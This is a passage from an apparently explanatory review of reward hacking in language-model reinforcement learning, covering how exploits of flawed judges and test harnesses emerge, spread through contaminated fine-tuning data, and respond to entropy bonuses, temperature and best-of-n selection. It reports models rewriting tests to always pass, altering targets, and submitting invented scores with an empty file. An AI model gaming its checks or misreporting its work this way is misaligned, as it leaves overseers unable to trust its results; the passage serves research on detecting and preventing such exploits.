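The second pair also shows that a policy can replace its first exploit with another. Four runs used the first two pairs, and in three of them the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Early on, these judges accepted about 22% of answers, so both patterns scored well above the average of their GRPO groups. Once most answers consist of an exploit that the judge accepts 69% of the time, the average is close to 69%, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still spread,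 provided the policy still produces it. In the remaining run, the more acceptable pattern had vanished from the samples, and the first exploit remained.

To imitate a developer who patches one flaw in a judge, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy had originally exploited a different pattern, and it exploited that one again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and it found another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the original. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four repeated runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

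The fourth prediction failed because, as in the two-output calculation, a pattern gains only by its margin over what the judge already accepts. That margin was four points here, since the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and 26% of the policy's answers overall. Lyu and colleagues also computed a score that builds in the margin, for a pattern with propensity *p* and false-positive rate *f* and a judge that accepts a share *q* of answers at the start:

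$$\text{score} = p \cdot \frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The denominator is the spread of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time scores 0.92*p* on hard problems, where *q* is 22%, and zero on easy problems, where the judge also accepts 60% of ordinary answers. This helps explain why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread on easy problems. The score reaches an AUROC of 0.993, although Lyu and colleagues treat it as a secondary analysis.

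### Exploits too rare to count

All of this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on problems with whole-number answers. The detectors looked for 14 known kinds of exploit, and a larger policy might find others. The planting is a more serious limitation. Without it, the policy exploited nothing in any of the three control runs, or in the separate unplanted run, which had five suspicious answers in 76,800 samples. The experiments therefore show which flaw a policy ends up exploiting once it has some propensity to exploit several, but not whether a policy this small would develop those propensities without planting. Extrapolated far beyond its data, the fitted line for timing puts takeoff at an exposure of 0.03 after roughly 10,000 steps.

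If a pattern is missing from 4,000 samples, its propensity is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence, which caps its exposure at about 0.19 rewards per step in a setting like this one. By the same extrapolation, an exposure of 0.19 leads to takeoff after about 1,600 steps, so the check is reassuring for a run of 300 steps but not for one of several thousand.

Drawing more samples soon becomes expensive. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI tried a statistical shortcut called importance sampling. Suppose that a certain way of starting to reason leads to an exploit half the time, but the policy starts that way only once in a million answers. A second model, which starts that way once in ten answers, can supply examples. Each one then counts for less, in proportion to how much rarer it is under the policy:

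$$\Pr(\text{exploit}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(z)}{q(z)} \cdot \Pr(\text{exploit} \mid z)\right]$$

*z* is the opening of the reasoning, π(*z*) is its probability under the policy, and *q*(*z*) is its probability under the second model. This *q* is different from the acceptance rate above. In the example, the weight is one in 100,000, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.00001, or one exploit in two million answers.

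It is hard to find openings that lead to exploits and that the policy might plausibly write. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the policy on coding problems paired with exploitative solutions, with no reasoning included. When the copy reasoned about a problem, its reasoning still sounded like the original model's but tended to end in an exploit. EleutherAI used the first few words of that reasoning as the openings.

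The test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and coding problems whose checkers each contained a deliberate flaw. EleutherAI fine-tuned the model on examples of exploits and saved versions along the way. Fine-tuning was cheaper than reinforcement learning and gave a more predictable learning curve. EleutherAI's write-up is inconsistent about which exploits were in the training data, so the model may have already seen the ones it was tested on. To get the true exploit rates for comparison, EleutherAI sampled the model directly, with 64 attempts per problem at the early stages.

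| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

At the first three of these steps, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They became roughly right only when exploits were common enough to count directly. The estimate of 1.4, which is impossible for a probability, shows how much a few heavily weighted samples can change the result. A developer who relied on the first estimate would have expected three exploits in a billion answers from a model that was producing about three in ten thousand.

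The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Across 16 cases, the trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. EleutherAI itself calls this task too easy, because it mostly involved telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on something else.

### Accidents first

EleutherAI searched the reasoning that preceded real exploits for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At step 15, 35 of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning, but by step 44 only 32 of 192 lacked one. Most early exploits came from ordinary attempts at the problem that happened to trigger a flaw in the checker. EleutherAI attributes the low estimates to openings full of talk about cheating, which missed these exploits.

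*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) seems at first to find the opposite order. The researchers trained open models on competitive-programming problems with an incomplete test harness that had three loopholes. One was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how. Two other language models graded the replies. In the main runs, with a 14-billion-parameter coding model, signs of judging correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, signs of predicting the tests' verdict at step 47, and signs of reasoning about loopholes at step 103. Sustained exploitation began at about step 164. The researchers conclude that the model comes to understand the evaluator's gaps before it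 exploits them.

The paper's definition of sustained exploitation, however, requires at least 25% of the model's solutions to be exploits at two successive checks, and exploits appeared well before that. In solutions the paper reproduces, the model already uses the always-equal object at step 40, with reasoning that presents it as a legitimate way to pass. When the model discussed fixed examples of exploits, it explained them as correct solutions in 82% of replies at step 40 and 14% at step 200. The share of replies in which it admitted that the exploits failed the task rose from 11% to 74%. The two studies are consistent if the first exploits are accidents, rewards make them more common, and the model learns to describe the trick before exploits become frequent. A monitor that searches for incriminating words would then miss the accidental stage, when there are fewest exploits to remove.

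OpenAI reports a similar change in its commercial models. Over some of their capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, o3 and newer models reasoned more often about how a task is rewarded and graded.

### Where the propensity comes from

Lyu and colleagues planted the propensities deliberately. In ordinary training, propensities can come from pretraining, fine-tuning data, or earlier rewards for other exploits.

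*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that helps separate these. The model receives some numbers and a target and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target, as in the television game Countdown. It can edit both the solution file and the test file. The proxy score is whether the test passes, and the true score is whether the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly. Rewriting the test so that it always passes earns full reward, so the false-positive rate for that exploit is 100% for every model.

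Of eight open models trained by reinforcement learning on this task with no preparation, two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. Because the loophole was identical for all eight, the difference has to come from the models, including how often each tried the trick and how much reward it earned for honest work. Pretraining is one possible cause, but the models also differ in size and later training, and the study did not vary the pretraining data. Developers do treat pretraining data as adjustable, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists its composition among the changes behind the model's improved alignment.

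The evidence on fine-tuning data is much stronger. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on solutions written by a more capable model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as many developers would. o4-mini had sometimes cheated on problems it could not solve, and those solutions stayed in the data because they also passed the test. They made up 1.2% of the final set, or about 190 examples.

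After fine-tuning on this set, models that had resisted the exploit began to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the test in 96% of its answers. When the cheating examples were removed beforehand, exploitation stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model reached its highest true score of any condition. The rest of the training was the same, so the cheating examples probably caused the exploitation.

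They also varied the dose, making 5%, 10% or 20% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples cheating ones. Three small models began to exploit the test sooner at the higher doses. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every dose, but took longer at lower ones. Two other models levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the lowest dose, and at around 45% to 52% with the higher ones. A lower dose can therefore delay an exploit in one model and limit it in another.

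The examples also influenced which exploit emerged. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been shown o4-mini's cheating, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach and never touched the test. Both exploits were available to both models and earned full reward.

Contaminated training data does not by itself determine whether a model learns to exploit the evaluator. Llama-3.1-8B kept its exploitation near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated set, and Khalifa and colleagues can only speculate about why. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task with demonstrations, 10% of which show cheating. Training on the test result alone again led quickly to exploitation. A method that also learned a reward from the demonstrations largely avoided exploitation and was nearly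 as accurate as training on the true score, probably because 90% of the demonstrations were honest.

A policy can also carry over a tendency to exploit flaws from earlier reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at about step 180, when 40% of its solutions were exploits, and trained the copies further with different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its exploits within 60 steps. When they rewarded only genuinely correct solutions, exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps of this, they restored the flawed tests, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to appear when the model first started training.

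The model's answers to direct questions about loopholes had hardly changed in the meantime, and Beigi and colleagues take this as evidence that the honest reward suppressed the behaviour but left the ability in place. The exploits may have returned quickly for a simpler reason. They still made up 3% of the model's solutions when the flawed tests came back, probably far more than at the very start, and exploits spread sooner when a model already produces them more often, whether or not it has any lasting understanding. Telling the two explanations apart would require training a model with the same 3% starting rate but no history of exploitation.

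### Seven exploiters that did not emerge

A policy can sample an exploit, earn more reward from it, and still not adopt it. The LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports seven failed attempts to use GRPO to train a model that exploits its reward. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word, and coloured tiles mark letters that are in the right place (green) or in the word but misplaced (yellow). The author rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter model for coloured tiles and expected it to learn to collect them without solving the puzzle.

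The early attempts mostly made the model better at Wordle. Two of them raised its success rate from 57.5% to 66.5% and 68%, even though the second rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones. The author then calculated that, with tile rewards averaged over the turns of a game, collecting tiles scored only 0.03 to 0.04 more than ordinary play, which left hardly any advantage to reinforce.

In the sixth attempt, rewards added up over the game, so longer games earned more. Collecting tiles earned about 1.2 more than solving quickly, and the model was already playing some long games that scored well. During training, the average game length rose to the maximum of six turns, and the reward climbed. The behaviour then faded, and by the last checkpoint games averaged 3.75 turns. A seventh attempt, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, also failed.

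This is a very small model, and each attempt ran only once. The sixth lasted 100 groups, or 800 games at the testbed's usual eight per group, while each of Lyu and colleagues' runs used 76,800 answers. The exploit might therefore have returned with more training. Still, the model was exposed to the exploit at the end of the run, and the exploit still had a large advantage. The post gives no tested explanation for the reversal. The author finally instilled the habit, which the model had learned and then lost during reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the model on 16,000 moves from a scripted player that chased yellow tiles. An earlier try with 8,000 moves had fallen short. The fine-tuned model's success rate fell to 12.5% as its proxy score rose.

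### Exploits in the laboratories' own models

Outsiders can usually test only the finished models from large commercial training runs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives models long tasks with files and a command line and logs whether they take shortcuts. In one case, a model that had to train and evaluate a classifier read the script that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the trained model, and handed in invented scores with an empty file.

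Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap is far too large to be chance, but Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' entire later training differed. He did not test the pretrained model they share, so reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's rate, supervised training may have lowered V3's, or both.

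Such rates also depend on the tasks. When Thaman made the honest route longer and left the shortcuts unchanged, V3's rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on small machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Its graders judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking, and the agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. The benchmarks and models are too different to show a trend, but a rate measured on one set of tasks can't be taken as a model's general propensity to hack.

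OpenAI has described one exploit that arose in its own training. With GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced this to the training of a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal meant to pick out good answers also favoured creature metaphors. "Nerdy" responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses, on average.

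The Deep Feed (2026), summarising OpenAI's analysis, reports that the goblin habit also spread in answers without the "Nerdy" prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. Some of the outputs that training had rewarded went into the fine-tuning data for later models, which learned the habit as a general way of writing. The habit spread by the same route as in Countdown-Code, except that the contaminated examples came from the company's own earlier reinforcement learning instead of another model's cheating. OpenAI has not published the starting propensities or the reward signal's error rates, so we cannot use this case to test whether exposure would have predicted the goblins.

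The remedies targeted both factors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the faulty reward signal, which lowers the false-positive rate, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, which lowers the propensity. Anthropic reports that it is fixing and removing training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, which also targets the false-positive rate, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. OpenAI's repair came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested the model noticed the goblins at once.

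## Do entropy bonuses help a policy find exploits?

Filtering the training data, as OpenAI did with the goblins, changes what a policy is likely to produce before reinforcement learning starts. An entropy bonus changes it during training by adding a reward for variety. *Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

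It is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer, and log *N* for one that spreads evenly over *N* answers (logarithms here are natural). With a bonus of weight τ, training maximises

$$J_\tau(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) + \tau H(\pi)$$

Programmers of game-playing and robot-control systems have long used entropy bonuses to keep a policy from settling on the first strategy that works. Early in training, the bonus makes a rare exploit easier to find. Later, it can make the policy use that exploit less often if there are few ways to carry it out.

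### Where the bonus leads in the end

Move a sliver of probability from answer *z* to answer *y*. The average reward changes in proportion to *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*), and the bonus in proportion to τ[log π(*z*) − log π(*y*)]. At the best policy no such move helps, so *r*(*y*) − τ log π(*y*) must be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\tau}}$$

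Here *r* is the proxy score. The true score appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a question has 1,000 honest answers that each score 0.8 and one exploit that scores 1.0. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy always gives the exploit. With a bonus of weight τ = 0.1, the exploit is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as any single honest answer, but there are 1,000 honest answers, so it gets only 0.7% of the probability. At τ = 0.02, it is about 22,000 times as likely as each honest answer and gets 96%. The exploit and the honest answers each get half the probability when τ is about 0.029.

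An exploit with many variants is much harder to dilute. If *K* versions of it each score *D* more than *N* honest answers, exploits make up more than half of the outputs whenever *D* > τ log(*N*/*K*). With the same 1,000 honest answers:

| Versions of the exploit | Exploits' share at τ = 0.1 | Exploits' share at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 96% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 42% | over 99.9% |
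| 1,000 | 88% | over 99.9% |

A policy can word a confident bluff in many ways, but the bare phrase "Thought process:" is a single string. The broadest flaws are those where the evaluator ignores part of the answer, because the policy can put anything there. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one completely free token adds log 50,000 ≈ 10.8 to the entropy. At τ = 0.02, that is worth 0.22 in reward, slightly more than the gap between the exploit and the honest answers in the example.

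*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) examines why entropy bonuses do so little for language models. It bounds the reward a policy can lose to the bonus by τ, the bonus's weight, times the log of the ratio of possible responses to best ones. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were best but not when only one was. "Best" here means highest-scoring, so the effect Shen treats as a defect also protects against exploits that few responses achieve. Shen proposes computing the entropy over only the more likely tokens at each step. This should weaken the protection against exploits made of ordinary words, and it doesn't raise the probability of tokens outside that set.

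Some theorists describe the bonus as protection against a wrong score. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) both prove that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst result over a limited set of alternative reward functions. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) model an adversary who chooses the alternative reward function. With *N* possible answers, the adversary lowers the score of answer *y* by τ log(*N*π(*y*)), so the answers the policy favours lose most. The reduction can't exceed τ log *N*, which in the first example is 0.14 at τ = 0.02 and 0.69 at τ = 0.1. Both limits are too small to account for an exploit whose proxy score is 1.0 and whose true score is zero.

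### While the exploit is still rare

The two-output calculation, with one honest answer and one exploit, needs only one extra term for the bonus. The exploit's probability now grows as

$$p' = 2p^2(1-p)^2\left[\,D + \tau \log\frac{1-p}{p}\,\right]$$

The logarithm is large when *p* is small, so the bonus acts as additional reward for whichever output is rare. Starting from 0.1% of outputs, with the exploit scoring 0.2 more than the honest answer:

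| Bonus weight τ | Time until the exploit is half of outputs | Exploit's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,530 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 1,600 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 660 | 88% |

The larger bonus makes the exploit emerge almost four times sooner and barely dilutes it, because this model has only one honest answer. The bonus also shortens the delay that honest work can cause. In the earlier example with three outputs, a policy that had settled on the honest answer gained only 0.1 by switching to the exploit. If the exploit then makes up one output in 10,000, a bonus of 0.02 adds 0.18 to that gain, and the exploit grows nearly three times as fast.

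The bonus can also make the policy more likely to sample an exploit for the first time, in a way that the reward cannot. The training program can compute the entropy at each position from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the bonus raises the probability of tokens that the policy has not sampled.

For text, the effect of an entropy bonus depends on how the program measures entropy. Suppose an exploit string appears once in 100,000 answers. That is rare for a behaviour, but an honest answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁶. The exploit is therefore far more likely than any one such answer, and a bonus on the entropy of whole answers would favour the long honest answers over it. The usual bonus in GRPO, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines it, is the average entropy of the individual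 token choices. This bonus flattens every choice a little, which makes the model more likely to stop straight after "Thought process:" but also more likely to write nonsense.

That makes the weight hard to set. According to the same paper, a large coefficient raises entropy rapidly and a small one has no effect. Shen shows a run with a constant coefficient in which entropy was steady at first but fluctuated sharply after step 200. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), however, reports that a tuned fixed coefficient improved GRPO's results, and that adjusting the amount of entropy during training improved them further. A language model may therefore spend much of its training far from the optimum above, so the formula is at best a rough guide to how much probability the model gives an exploit.

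### Turning up the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature adds variety without changing the training objective. The network gives each possible next token a logit *z*, and the program draws the token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) recommends a higher temperature to get more varied answers for training.

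Temperature can have a large effect on the probability of a rare token. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, and one has a probability of one in 10,000 at *T* = 1. Its probability is one in 100,000 at *T* = 0.8 and about one in 2,150 at *T* = 1.2, so raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 makes it 46 times as likely.

Once an exploit dominates a policy's answers, sampling at a higher temperature can make it less frequent. Khalifa and colleagues report that a model that had learned to disable the tests in Countdown-Code exploited them in 96.3% of answers when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Temperature barely affected their other exploiting model, which changed the target number instead. Both models were measured after training. During training, a policy can cancel a higher temperature by widening the gaps between its logits, since the objective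 doesn't reward variety. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that changing the temperature alone did not stop entropy from collapsing under GRPO.

### Paying for surprise

Other bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form, which adds a scaled "intrinsic" reward to the reward from the environment. A novelty bonus may equal 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, and a curiosity bonus may reward errors in the agent's prediction of what happens next.

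A novelty bonus should help a policy find an exploit without drawing the policy away from it afterwards. In CoastRunners, the first visit to the lagoon would earn a bonus of 1 and the hundredth a bonus of 0.1, and by then the targets there would provide the reward. An entropy bonus, by contrast, keeps rewarding varied actions throughout training.

Curiosity bonuses can themselves be exploited, as in the well-known noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting the bonus by watching a screen of random static, because it can never learn to predict the static. The flaw here is in the bonus, which is part of the proxy score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

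Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that better training would not cure the attraction to useless randomness, because even optimal policies can have it. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and leaves the display off, or plays with a display that shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Under a count-based novelty bonus, every optimal policy skips the inspection when the scoring period is at least 64 steps. Two standard rewards for surprise give the same result.

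A common remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which prediction error falls, because prediction error on random static doesn't fall. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a shift from rewarding what surprises the agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method of this kind but still calls the problem open.

### What the experiments vary

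A clean test would plant a rare exploit, vary only the entropy bonus, and record when the exploit becomes common. None of the following experiments does all three.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closest to varying the entropy bonus alone. They trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on small text-based grid worlds. In one, modelled on a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a proxy score of about 22 and a true score near zero. Completing laps would have earned a true score of about 50. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 did not change the exploits. At 0.1, the models produced incoherent text and training broke down. They report no values in between.

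Here the models found the exploit first, and training never sampled an honest lap. An effective entropy bonus should therefore have helped the models find the honest lap, but the one used here did not. Their explanation is that randomness in individual tokens varies single moves, while finishing a lap requires sticking to a different route for many moves. By the same reasoning, an entropy bonus would not help a policy find an exploit that takes many coordinated steps. In another of the grid worlds, a prompt that urged the model to explore delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

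Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, varied the sampling temperature while rewarding a coding model for its own confidence. The model exploited this reward by writing short, overconfident answers, which in the main runs shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer. With each of four confidence measures, accuracy ended between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points lower at a temperature of 1.2 than at 0.8. This is weak evidence that more varied sampling increases exploitation of an ordinary test suite or judge, because a confidence reward directly favors low entropy and the runs differed in length.

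More samples per question also give a policy more chances to draw a rare exploit. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with known loopholes and found that using more samples per question, within a range of 16 to 64, could make exploits reach half of all answers at an earlier training step. But going from 16 samples to 64 also roughly doubles GRPO's largest possible advantage, so GRPO also reinforces a lone exploit more strongly. They also found that policies with a higher initial rate of exploitation did not always reach the halfway point sooner, so the initial rate alone is not a reliable predictor of timing.

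*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) links exploration to sudden exploits more directly, though the evidence is weak. Of the exploits found by A3C, an algorithm that explores aggressively, 34% appeared suddenly, compared with an average of 24%. But A3C differs from the other algorithms in many ways besides how much it explores.

The belief that an entropy bonus makes exploits emerge sooner therefore rests mainly on the equations, along with evidence that exploits which start out more common usually spread sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides some of that evidence. A small model wrote stories and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Copper" began in 0.31% of stories and reached half of them in 45 steps, while "Tuesday" began in 0.16% and was still just short of half after 100. Doubling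 the starting rate of "Tuesday" with a bonus or a higher temperature might have shortened the wait by more than half, although the words also differ in how naturally they fit the story.

### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Researchers have also studied whether entropy explains gains in accuracy. Some mathematics models improve when trained on *spurious rewards*, scores unrelated to whether the answer is right. One proposed explanation is that this training makes the policy more confident, and that confidence by itself improves accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each answer a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Averaged over six runs, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 64% to 70% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 66% to 74% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at about 48%.

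Entropy did not explain the pattern. With GRPO's usual clipping, the 7-billion-parameter model's entropy fell steadily. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often still improved. On harder problems with clipping, entropy fell but accuracy did not improve. The researchers conclude that neither higher nor lower entropy reliably causes better performance.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, random scoring lowers the correct answers' total advantage by an expected *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, which is 4 when 8 of 16 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect evaluator would have given the correct answers this same total advantage, so random scoring leaves nothing to learn from on average. The argument explains why strong models are steadier under random rewards better than it explains their gains.

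A random score has no exploit to find, but the study shows that entropy can change a great deal without an entropy bonus. For a policy with two outputs and no clipping, Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards reduce entropy on average when the more likely output has a probability below 82.4%, and increase it above that. A noisy evaluator could therefore make a rare exploit more common in a policy that strongly favors another output, as a small entropy bonus would. The effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so it should be slight at the learning rates these runs use.

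## How far into an evaluator's errors does best-of-n selection reach?

Unlike an entropy bonus, which changes the policy during training, best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. A program draws *n* answers to one question, the evaluator scores them all, and the program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The simplest case compares whole answers, but some systems also select among partly finished ones.

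Training usually has to reward an exploit many times before it spreads. In best-of-*n* selection, an exploit that appears in only one of the *n* answers reaches the user if that answer scores highest. But selection doesn't change the policy, so nothing carries over to the next question.

### The odds of returning a rare exploit

Take an exploit with propensity *p* that outscores every other answer. Best-of-n returns it whenever at least one of the draws is the exploit, which has probability

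$$1 - (1-p)^n \le np$$

If the policy produces the exploit once in 10,000 answers, the chance that at least one of *n* answers contains it is 0.16% at *n* = 16, 9.5% at *n* = 1,000 and 63% at *n* = 10,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability for any answer *y*, assuming no two answers have the same score. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the share that score strictly lower. Selection returns *y* when all *n* draws score no higher than *y* and at least one of them is *y* itself, so

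$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The difference of the two powers factorises into *F*(*y*) − *F*⁻(*y*), which is π(*y*), times a sum of *n* terms, each at most 1. A single round of best-of-16 can therefore make an answer at most 16 times as common, however badly the evaluator overrates it. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive the same limit in *BOND*.

Researchers usually describe how far selection has moved a policy by its *KL divergence* from the original. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over answers drawn from the new distribution:

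$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_n(y) \ln \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every single answer is rare, the KL cost of best-of-n has a simple form. Let *u* be the winner's percentile, meaning the share of the policy's answers that score below it. The best of *n* draws has a percentile with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln *u* under that density is −1/*n*, so the cost is

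$$\ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is loose when the top-scoring answer is common. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

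If a policy moves all of its probability onto an exploit that it originally produced with probability *p*, its KL divergence from the original policy is ln(1/*p*), which is 9.21 nats when *p* is one in 10,000. The table assumes that every other answer is individually very rare.

| Samples *n* | Chance of returning the exploit | KL cost by the formula | True KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
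| 16 | 0.16% | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.21 | 8.18 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10.51 | 9.21 |

Most of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy comes from changes unrelated to the exploit. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and makes this exploit four times as common, raising it from 0.01% to 0.04% of answers. A policy that changed only the exploit's probability could raise it to 10% with a KL divergence of 0.6 nats. So a small KL divergence from the original policy is weak evidence that the new policy isn't exploiting the evaluator.

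### Evaluators that only pass or fail

A test suite doesn't rank the programs that pass it. When several pass, the selection has to break the tie at random, and an exploit has no advantage over a correct answer. Suppose the policy solves a question with probability *s* and the evaluator's false-positive rate is ε. The chance that a passing answer is wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,\varepsilon}{s + (1-s)\,\varepsilon}$$

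This expression depends heavily on the question's difficulty but not on the number of samples. With ε at 2%, a passing answer is wrong 2% of the time if the policy solves the question half the time, 66% if it does so one time in 100, and 95% if one time in 1,000. Drawing more samples mainly helps on hard questions, where a passing answer is least likely to be correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the measured share of false positives grew with the number of attempts a problem needed before one passed.

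Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that false positives cap the accuracy of this kind of resampling, however much compute is used. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

### The winner's curse

When nobody knows what an auctioned item is worth, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated it most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies this idea, known as the winner's curse, to selection by a graded score.

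Suppose ten answers are equally good and the evaluator adds a random error to each, with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's proxy score will be about 1.54 too high on average, because the answer with the largest error wins. An error that is the same for every answer doesn't change which one wins, since, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

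In practice, answers differ in quality too. Suppose the true scores and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winner's expected true score is then its proxy score times the true scores' share of the total variance, which here is one half.

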